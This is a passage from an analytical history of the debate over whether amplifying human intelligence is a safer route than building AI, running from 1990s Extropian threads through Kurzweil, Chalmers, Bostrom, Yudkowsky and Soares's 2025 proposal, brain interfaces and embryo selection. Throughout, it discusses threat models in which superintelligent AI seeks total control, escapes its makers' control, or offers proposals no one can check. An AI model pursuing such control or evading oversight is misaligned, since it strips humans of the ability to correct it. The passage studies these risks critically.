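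This comes closer to Vinge's sentence about participation than anything in the invited comments, and it adds the reason he left out, which is that people who become the superintelligence do not have to trust it. But that reassures only those who are included, as den Otter more or less admitted. Den Otter's plan was for a "Singularity Club", open to anyone who saw what was coming, whose members would watch one another closely and upload at the same moment. Den Otter thought the fate of everyone else was very uncertain.

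The subject came up again in July 1999, when Paul Hughes, who posted as paul@i2.to, agreed with den Otter in a thread called *IA vs. AI*. Hughes had been promoting amplification over AI all along, but he felt he was in the minority, and he said this had alienated him from the movement more than anything else. He complained that most members treated AI researchers such as Moravec and Minsky as heroes, even though he believed many of them did not have people's best interests at heart. This is one member's impression, but it fits the 1998 discussion, where Extropians could want amplification for themselves without seeing it as an alternative to AI.

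Den Otter's later proposals make Vinge's warning about a sinister elite look reasonable. Before uploading themselves, the club members would test the procedure on animals and then on people who did not understand its full potential. Den Otter (1999) thought such "relatively 'clueless' yet eager volunteers" would be easy to find. Den Otter also believed that any rational superintelligence would seek total control and discard altruism as a leftover of evolution. If so, the uploaded members would be as dangerous to outsiders as an AI. Den Otter hoped that they would check one another, and that any who kept their altruism would protect ordinary people.

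Max More joined in and rejected the premise. In a passage quoted in a post of 1 August (Yudkowsky, 1999), More wrote that he would not want total control even if he had it himself, and that even "superpowerful and ultraintelligent beings should benefit from cooperation and exchange". Den Otter could not imagine why a being able to alter its mind and body at will would need anyone else.

### The odds and the deadline

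Yudkowsky (1999) gave his fullest reply in the *IA vs. AI* thread on 28 July. He said that he would rather trust an AI than an upload or himself, even from a purely selfish point of view. He argued that evolution had not designed human minds to survive changes to their structure, so an upgraded person was far more likely to go destructively insane. Whatever someone wanted to preserve would have a better chance in a clean design than in a "messy human conviction". He also thought that accurate uploading would need a superintelligence to supervise it, so the first people to try it would be suicide volunteers.

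The risk of insanity is a serious objection to uploads and drastic changes to the brain, but it does not apply to better tools or to small changes that people can test and undo. He offered less support for the other half of the comparison. Nobody had built a clean, elegant mind, and he put the chance that superintelligences would be benevolent at 50% because he found the evidence too contradictory to favor either outcome.

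He also argued that it was ten times better to concentrate on AI. He put den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload at 1%, as an extremely optimistic estimate, and the chance that AI would be benevolent at 10%, as an extremely pessimistic one. Den Otter objected that nobody would enter a machine that killed its users nine times out of ten, and that six thousand people could upload together as easily as six.

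The comparison's more basic flaw is that it sets a 1% chance of getting a place in the first group against a 10% chance that everyone survives. Someone outside the first group would also survive if its members were kind. Yudkowsky had made this point earlier in the exchange, suggesting that coming second would be much safer if the first uploads were charitable.

Yudkowsky's (1999) better argument, in *The Plan to Singularity*, was that a safer route is no use if a catastrophe comes first. He judged an action by adding up the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability. If AI has a 50% chance of arriving before the catastrophe and a 50% chance of being kind, it saves people 25% of the time. If amplification has only a 10% chance of arriving in time, it saves people at most 10% of the time, even if amplified people are certain to be kind.

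The catastrophe he had in mind was a war with nanotechnology, in which machines that build things molecule by molecule would produce weapons. He thought it might kill everyone. To see which technologies could come first, he estimated when each would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others had appeared:

| Development | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 |
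| Adults modified to be more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands joining a mind to a computer | 2020 |
| People modified in childhood start to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading available to everyone | 2060 |

By these figures, uploading had almost no chance of arriving before nanotechnology, which is a strong objection to den Otter's plan. But Yudkowsky expected amplified adults before AI, and he gave the computer headbands, which he named after Vinge, the same date as AI. His dates therefore rule out the slowest kinds of amplification but leave open the kind that Vinge had mostly written about. Yudkowsky's remaining reason for choosing AI was that money and programmers could speed it up more easily. He wanted to finish it between 2005 and 2010.

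The kind of nanotechnology Yudkowsky feared still did not exist in 2026, so the world had much more time than he thought. His estimate was not eccentric in 1999, since Drexler had suggested 2015. But Yudkowsky was willing to accept about even odds of human survival largely because he believed the alternative was probably worse, and without the deadline, den Otter's advice to wait looks better.

The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone could influence the result. Vinge hoped that people could use amplification to establish good initial conditions. Yudkowsky told den Otter in 1998 that what happened inside a singularity would depend far more on external factors than on how it started. In a March 1999 message about whom to trust to upload first, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that a sane person would do nothing irrevocable before becoming intelligent enough to reach "the same truth no matter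 what ideas we started out with". If all sufficiently intelligent minds reach the same conclusions, it hardly matters whether they began as humans or machines. Otherwise, starting with decent people could matter more than anything else, and so could the design of an AI's goals, which Yudkowsky had wanted to leave open.

Yudkowsky did find one use for amplified people as a safeguard. In the plan he imagined "Zetetics", people who would watch their own brain activity on a scanner and learn to notice when they were making excuses for what they already wanted to believe. He thought this might make some of them reliably hard to corrupt, so that a government with overwhelming power could hand that power to them. He considered such a handover very unlikely, but he called the training harmless and thought it was already technically possible. The training is a modest form of amplification aimed at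 motives, which Vinge had the most doubts about.

Yudkowsky remained willing to help people who wanted to work on amplification. In *IA projects (was IA vs. AI)* (1999), he offered den Otter advice, time in a brain scanner, and his genes, with permission to grow a clone. He said openly that his own purpose was to use amplification "as a means to AI". In July 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a seed AI.

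## How later readers revived or rejected the idea, 2000 to 2026

Yudkowsky had once wanted to build AI as soon as possible, but by 2025 he wanted governments to halt its development while scientists looked for ways to make people smarter. He had become the best-known advocate of amplification as a safety measure. He did not mention Vinge in his 2025 argument for it. Before then, most readers encountered the idea as a forecast by Ray Kurzweil, and philosophers worked out what it assumes about values.

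### Kurzweil's merger

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil, an American inventor known for machines that read print and recognise speech, predicted that machines would match human intelligence within twenty-five years. He also expected tiny robots in people's brains to help bring about an "intimate merger" of people and machines.

More had already defended the idea in February 2002, when he and Kurzweil compared their expectations in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil 2002). He thought that large networks of computers and users, or close links between people and computers, were likelier than a single runaway AI, citing Vinge's 1993 paper, which had listed all these routes. He did not argue that they were safer. He worried more that people would treat the Singularity as a kind of salvation and stop taking responsibility for the future.

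Kurzweil objected when More spoke of "the remaining human future". He preferred to call the period after the Singularity post-biological, because he thought it would still be human and keep people's better values. He added, "At least that is what we need to strive for". He reasoned that the new intelligence would come from human designs and from studying how the brain works, which he expected scientists to understand fully by 2029.

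This is a version of the hope that people will pass on their motives to AI, but being designed by humans is weak evidence for that, since people also design weapons and viruses. Engineers could copy how the brain sees and remembers without copying its affections. Developers also built AI without waiting to understand the brain.

Kurzweil also discussed how fast the change would be, which affects whether people could keep up. In his model, knowledge grows at a rate that depends on the available computing power. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially and each doubling takes the same time. Moravec had told him that this was too cautious, because separate inventions multiply one another's effects. If computing power is instead proportional to the square of knowledge, and the first doubling takes six months, the next takes three months and the one after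 that six weeks. Every later doubling would also fit within the first year. People who improved steadily could keep up with the first kind of growth but not the second. Kurzweil and Moravec agreed that the correct assumption was somewhere between their original ones, and Kurzweil was struck that such a small change in the formula made so much difference.

Vinge and Kurzweil (2002) answered questions online that June in *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*. Kurzweil said people would have to merge with the technology to avoid being crushed by it. They would start by placing billions of microscopic robots in the capillaries of their brains, then gradually become the machines. He expected superintelligences to look after unenhanced people as "transcendent servants", which would be a trivial burden for them.

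The host, the science fiction editor Gardner Dozois, hoped that the first superintelligences would be enhanced humans, since pure machines might cause problems. Vinge disagreed, saying one could argue the reverse because "We have so much bloody baggage that I'm not sure who to trust". Three years later, in a talk, he credited the argument to Mike Gannis.

Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked Kurzweil and Vinge what they would say to the first team to create an enhanced human or a self-improving AI. Kurzweil doubted there would be such a clear threshold, and suggested "Respect your elders". Vinge said he knew no surefire safety advice but thought arms races against the clock were the most likely to end in disaster.

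That week Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, complained that Kurzweil cared only about predicting the event and seemed baffled by the idea of influencing it. The complaint was a little unfair, since Kurzweil had told More that people must strive for a good outcome. But Kurzweil had also said that halting technological progress was essentially impossible, and compared laws against it to stones in a river. He presented the merger mainly as something that would happen, so he had little reason to ask whether people should choose it over the alternatives.

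### Yudkowsky prefers a designed mind

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how to build an AI that helps people and does not harm them. He recommended some of Vinge's novels but did not discuss Vinge's case for amplification. In the 1990s he had wanted to leave an AI's goals open. He now wanted the AI to care about what people want for themselves, and to understand the reasons for this well enough to correct its makers' mistakes.

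He considered whether an uploaded human, or a community of them, should become the first superintelligence instead. He answered that even someone with a working uploading machine should prefer a well-made Friendly AI to go first. He argued that people have an evolved tendency to abuse power, which an AI would lack unless somebody put it there. Developers could also test an AI in ways that nobody could test a person. They could shut down half its mind, feed it false information and add errors to its code, and see whether it still made the right moral decisions.

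This is Vinge's evolutionary objection, stated with much more confidence, and it has the same gap, because removing bad motives does not supply good ones. Yudkowsky knew this, and most of his document is about giving the AI the right goals. But he expected this to be a small part of the work, and estimated that even a hasty project would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it friendly.

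He also rejected any attempt to stop AI. He wrote that people who said "we" should give it up assumed a unity that humanity did not have, and that if "we" could give up AI, "we" could more easily end world hunger. He argued that a ban would leave AI to countries or groups that cared less about safety. He thought it was better to choose the technology one wanted and speed it up.

His rule allowed the launch of a less than perfect AI only if the extra risk of using it instead of an upload was small compared with the risk of a catastrophe while people waited. This left some room for amplification, because someone who came to think that AI was far more dangerous could apply the same rule and prefer the upload.

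Yudkowsky was less sure by the time he drafted a chapter on AI (Yudkowsky 2006) for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which came out in 2008. A blog later reposted part of it as *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009). He asked whether enhancing people first was possible before asking whether it was desirable, so that nobody would grow attached to an option that did not exist. His main example was again uploading. A computer that simulates every relevant detail of a brain needs far more useful computing power than the brain has, so by the time anyone could run an upload, there would be more than enough hardware for an AI that used it efficiently.

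The argument against uploads does not apply to drugs, genes or implants, which do not need a simulated brain. Yudkowsky allowed for this, writing that he had no strong confidence that AI was easier or safer than enhancement. He thought it possible that some enhancement technique was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter, and wrote that he "may switch jobs" if so.

### Values that come with the person

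The Australian philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument about inherited values more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), which cited Vinge's paper for the history of the term. Chalmers distinguished human-based systems, made by enhancing a brain or copying it into a computer ("uploading"), from systems that do not start from a human. A human-based system would probably keep the basic values of the person it came from, but its other values might change with its circumstances. For example, if everyone wants to survive, uploads may come to value other uploads more than biological people do. The differences could grow if someone copied one person many times or altered the copies.

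This explains why human ancestry would help without assuming that people are good. Enhancing a person requires preserving a full set of human values that already exists, while building a mind from scratch requires putting those values into it. But the example of the uploads shows that a shared value can still divide people, since the sides might fight because each wants to survive.

Chalmers thought that people in a world with superintelligence would face extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. He preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, but thought that matching the speed and capacity of machines would probably mean eventually giving up the biological brain entirely. Vinge's argument assumes that people keep pace with machines and that their motives survive. Keeping pace requires the most drastic changes to people, which makes the assumption about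 their motives harder to defend.

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, opens with a remark by Vinge. It compares AI built from scratch with emulations of human brains, and lists advantages that any software mind would have over a biological one. The skull limits a brain to roughly 85 to 100 billion neurons, and its signals travel at no more than about 75 metres per second. A software mind can move to larger and faster hardware, copy itself, and edit its own workings.

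An upload has nearly all of these advantages, while an enhanced biological brain has almost none. On this account, the mild kinds of amplification that are least likely to disturb a person's values are also too weak to compete with machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted work that reduces risk to move ahead of work that increases it, rather than a race between amplification and AI. The aim was to know how to make superhuman AI safe before anyone built it. Amplification would help if it sped up the work that reduces risk.

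In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, who had commented on Vinge's paper in 1998, included amplification among the ways to control a superintelligence. He separated methods that limit what a system can do from methods that shape its motives. One method of shaping motives, which he called augmentation, is to start with a system whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent. This doesn't apply to an AI built from scratch, which has no acceptable motives to begin with, but it might work for uploads, biologically enhanced people, and perhaps organisations.

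Bostrom saw that augmentation could fail if people's original motives weren't good enough. People are often cruel, and power tends to make them worse. Enhancement might also corrupt their motives, especially if it changed the brain drastically in ways nobody fully understood. He remarked that augmentation might look more attractive as people despaired of the other methods, which is roughly what later happened to Yudkowsky.

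*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of the book, summarises similar doubts about uploads. An upload accurate enough to do useful work might still be too inaccurate to preserve the original person's values. People would also understand modified uploads less well than ordinary ones. And research on uploading might produce AI first, because engineers could borrow some of the brain's methods long before they could copy a whole brain. Trying to take the safer path could then lead to AI that copies human abilities but not human values.

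### Augment people and halt AI

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed augmentation again in connection with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded under an earlier name.

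Yudkowsky and Soares gave their reasons for enhancing people in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement. They think that the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, can be solved, but that today's researchers are nowhere near solving it. Many researchers hope that AI will find the solution for them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to find it would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its proposals. They think smarter humans would be better candidates because humans come "pre-aligned". Smarter humans would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, and the smartest people have the same basic social motives as the rest.

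They want only modest enhancement, one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann. The enhanced researchers would work out how to design a safe superintelligence and leave the more extreme changes to it, rather than become superintelligences themselves. This avoids most of Vinge's worry about minds that outgrow themselves. It also avoids most of Chalmers's problem, because the researchers do not need to keep pace with machines.

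Yudkowsky and Soares insist that AI development must stop first, because people with amplified intelligence would need time. They write that making people smarter than Einstein is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 ...". Even people far more able than Einstein would probably fail under the pressure of an arms race, and even a large number of them might need decades.

| Question | Yudkowsky in 2001 | Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025 |
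|---|---|---|
| Whom is it safer to trust? | A well-designed AI, because people evolved to abuse power | Modestly enhanced people, because they share ordinary human motives |
| How do developers make AI? | Programmers design its goals | Companies grow it, and nobody understands the result |
| How hard is it to make AI safe? | A small part of the whole project | Far beyond today's researchers |
| What would enhanced people do? | Possibly become the first superintelligence | Solve the alignment problem |
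| Can the world stop AI? | No | It has to |

Yudkowsky's opinion of human nature changed less than it appears from the table. He and Soares still worry that the enhanced group might seize power, but they think this is manageable if the members are visibly altruistic from the start, become smarter only slowly and work within a well-designed institution. The alternative changed most. In 2001 he compared flawed people with an AI whose makers understood its goals and could test them, but by 2025 the comparison was with AI systems that he thought nobody understood. He had also always thought that enhancement was slow, but a long enough halt removes that objection.

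Yudkowsky and Soares reverse the place of amplification in Vinge's argument. Vinge turned to it because he thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, whereas they think it works only if people do prevent it, at least for some decades. Their plan requires less of the enhanced people and much more of governments. A halt would be useful even if enhancement failed, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask people who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway.

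The title of Faggella's podcast interview with Yudkowsky, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, comes close to the view that people often attribute to Vinge. Yudkowsky and Soares are more guarded. They say it is very uncertain whether augmentation would work, and they want people to explore other paths that do not involve AI.

The case for intelligence amplification depends heavily on whether greater intelligence would make researchers better judges of their own ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists who believed they were close to making gold. They think enhanced people might learn to notice when they were fooling themselves. They cite Einstein as someone who could reach the right theory from very little evidence, since he worked out general relativity long before satellites could confirm it. But he also spent his last decades on a unified theory that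 led nowhere. Von Neumann, their other example, favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Neither man was reliably right about questions he could not test. Someone slightly more intelligent might be more careful, but nobody has evidence that carefulness increases with that kind of ability.

### Companies that offer to merge people with AI

Elon Musk has presented Neuralink as a defence against AI since its early days. He has argued that if people cannot beat AI, they should join it, because otherwise they might become something like its pets. In 2017 he told the blog *Wait But Why* that people without disabilities might use such a device in eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027. In 2026 all of Neuralink's users were still patients. At a presentation in June 2025, Neuralink said it planned implants with more than 25,000 channels by 2028 and hoped to start showing by then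 what a connection to AI would be like.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar argument in his essay *The Merge* (2017). He expected conflict between two species that both wanted to dominate the planet, and thought a merger was probably the best case for humans. In January 2026 he and several co-founders announced Merge Labs, a company that aims to connect with brain cells using molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. It had raised about $250 million, some of it from OpenAI. The company publicly justified its work mostly in terms of ability and experience, and gave no date for a product that would let people keep up with AI.

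A faster link between brain and machine might not speed up conscious thought. Even if it did, merging with a machine would protect people only if they could direct it. A link that can write to the brain also lets the machine influence the person, while someone without one can at least switch off the screen and talk to a friend.

Altman and Musk also have a conflict of interest. Altman leads one of the companies whose products would make a merger seem necessary, and Musk has an AI company too. They may still be right, but their wish to merge is not independent evidence that merging is safe.

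Yudkowsky and Soares show much less interest in brain-computer interfaces. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they list ten works that address the technical challenge directly. Seven are about changing or selecting embryos and reproductive cells. Only one is about brain-computer interfaces, and they describe it as speculation.

### Smarter children

The simplest genetic method is already on sale. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos, and a laboratory can estimate from each one's DNA how the future child will compare with its siblings. This estimate, called a polygenic score, adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported that the American company Heliospect Genomics was offering to screen up to 100 embryos for $50,000, and that its staff had spoken of gains of more than six IQ points.

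In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated the most that selecting among a couple's embryos could raise IQ. They assumed that the predictable differences among the embryos have a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so selecting it gains about 11.5 points. Each extra embryo helps less than the last, so the best of a hundred gains about 19 points and the best of a thousand about 24.

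Real polygenic scores predict much less than this. Ehud Karavani and colleagues found in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that using the scores of the time to choose among ten embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points. Better scores have since raised the figure, but even a perfect polygenic score would not produce the researchers whom Yudkowsky and Soares want. On the usual scale, a one-in-a-million IQ is about 171.

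Selection could matter more if very many people used it. If IQ follows a bell curve, raising everyone's score by ten points would make scores above 171 about 22 times as common. If only 1% of parents took part, that generation would have only about a fifth more people with such scores.

Advocates therefore look to stronger methods. Shulman and Bostrom described repeated selection, in which a laboratory turns cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, uses them to make new embryos, and selects again. Several generations of selection might then take only a few years. They thought five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might raise IQ by as much as 65 points. Another approach is to edit many genes in one embryo.

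Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who now promotes such methods, reviewed the field in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He started from an obstacle he calls Algernon's law. If evolution could have made a change to the brain but didn't, the change probably would not have helped people leave more descendants. An easy increase in intelligence should therefore either have a hidden drawback or be something evolution could not have produced.

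Benson-Tilsen sees several ways around this. Scientists could select more strongly than evolution did, which would remove harmful mutations faster than they accumulate, or use resources that evolution lacked. The drawback might also no longer matter, like the food Yudkowsky thought a larger brain would need. These are good reasons to think improvement is possible, but they don't show that a particular change is harmless. A drawback that evolution selected against could still matter to the person who has it.

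In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen defended human intelligence amplification as a way to reduce the risk of extinction. He used a "reversal test", a method from Bostrom's work on enhancement. He argued that if making people less smart would not lower the risk, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making people smarter would probably lower it.

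The test is good at exposing status quo bias, but an opponent can reject its first step. A less intelligent humanity would build superhuman AI later, if at all, so it could well be safer from that danger. The argument is stronger for dangers that people did not create, such as asteroids. With AI, more depends on what the smarter people would work on.

### Whether they would grow up in time

If a couple chose an embryo at the end of 2026, their child would be born in the autumn of 2027 and turn 25 in 2052. Stronger methods would take longer. Katsuhiko Hayashi of Osaka University, a leading researcher on making eggs and sperm from other cells, told the *Guardian* in July 2025 that his laboratory was about seven years from making them from human cells. If doctors could safely begin repeated selection a year later, which is optimistic, the first children would turn 25 in about 2059. Since 2015,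 Congress has barred American regulators from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, when the child would be two or three. In a debate that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, when the child would be about twelve. Enhanced children could help with the first superhuman AI only if a halt held for at least twelve years past Erdil's date, or more than twenty past Patel's.

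Some supporters conclude that only adults are worth enhancing. A contributor to *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* is enthusiastic about enhancement but thinks there is too little time to raise a generation of children to solve the problem. In a 2023 analysis on Yudkowsky and Soares's reading list, Denecke and Korpan argue that editing genes in the brain might make an adult significantly smarter.

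Editing genes in adult brains would save a quarter of a century, but it is much harder than editing an embryo. An embryo begins as one cell, while an adult brain has tens of billions of neurons, and a treatment would have to reach a large share of them without causing harm. Many of the relevant genes also act while the brain is forming, so changing them later may have little effect. Nobody has shown that such editing makes a person smarter.

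Adults have another advantage over embryos, which discussions of timetables tend to miss. Yudkowsky and Soares want people who are already visibly altruistic, and think humans have some chance of telling who is really kind. They could judge adult volunteers this way but not embryos, and a brilliant child might grow up to be selfish or choose an unrelated career, such as music.

### Consent, inequality and faster AI

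A child selected or edited for intelligence would never have agreed to the project. Defenders of selection reply that no child consents to its genes, and that parents already make choices that shape a child's mind. The reply is fairly strong for choosing among embryos that a couple has already made, since each could have been born anyway. It is weaker for editing, where a mistake could affect the child and any descendants. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had not reproduced the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and nobody knew what his versions would do. An intelligence project would involve many more edits, and the children would also bear the burden of having been born to save the world.

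Vinge's warning about an elite applies especially to genetic methods. In the 2002 chat, Kurzweil answered the question of who would be left behind by saying that technologies start out unaffordable and end up almost free. This has happened with telephones, which people can replace, but someone born before a genetic method became cheap could not receive it later. Public funding could widen access for later children, but each generation would still keep the advantages it was born with.

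Yudkowsky and Soares grant the ethical problems and say people must weigh them against the danger of superintelligence. That is a reasonable way to compare a known harm with a greater one. It works less well here because they are so unsure that the plan would succeed, and a child bears the risks of editing whether or not the project helps anyone.

The objection closest to their own concerns is that smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner. Suppose developers need ten more years to create superintelligence, while safety researchers need twenty to learn how to control it. If enhanced people double the speed of both, superintelligence still comes first, in five years, and the means to control it in ten. For safety research to finish first without slowing AI development, enhancement would have to multiply its speed by more than twice as much as it multiplies the speed of AI development.

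Bostrom gave a reason to expect some difference of this kind. Developers can improve AI largely by trial and error, but they may get only one chance to control a superintelligence. Succeeding the first time takes foresight, and intelligence should help more with foresight than with trial and error. However, AI companies can pay enhanced people far more than safety institutes can, and AI development offers quicker success.

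Yudkowsky and Soares add that smarter people could help in ways other than research. They might design better treaties and institutions. If many smarter people were speeding up medicine and science, the public would also have less reason to accept the risks of superhuman AI to get those benefits. This might weaken demand for AI among people who want cures, but it would do less to restrain a government that wants an advantage over its rivals.
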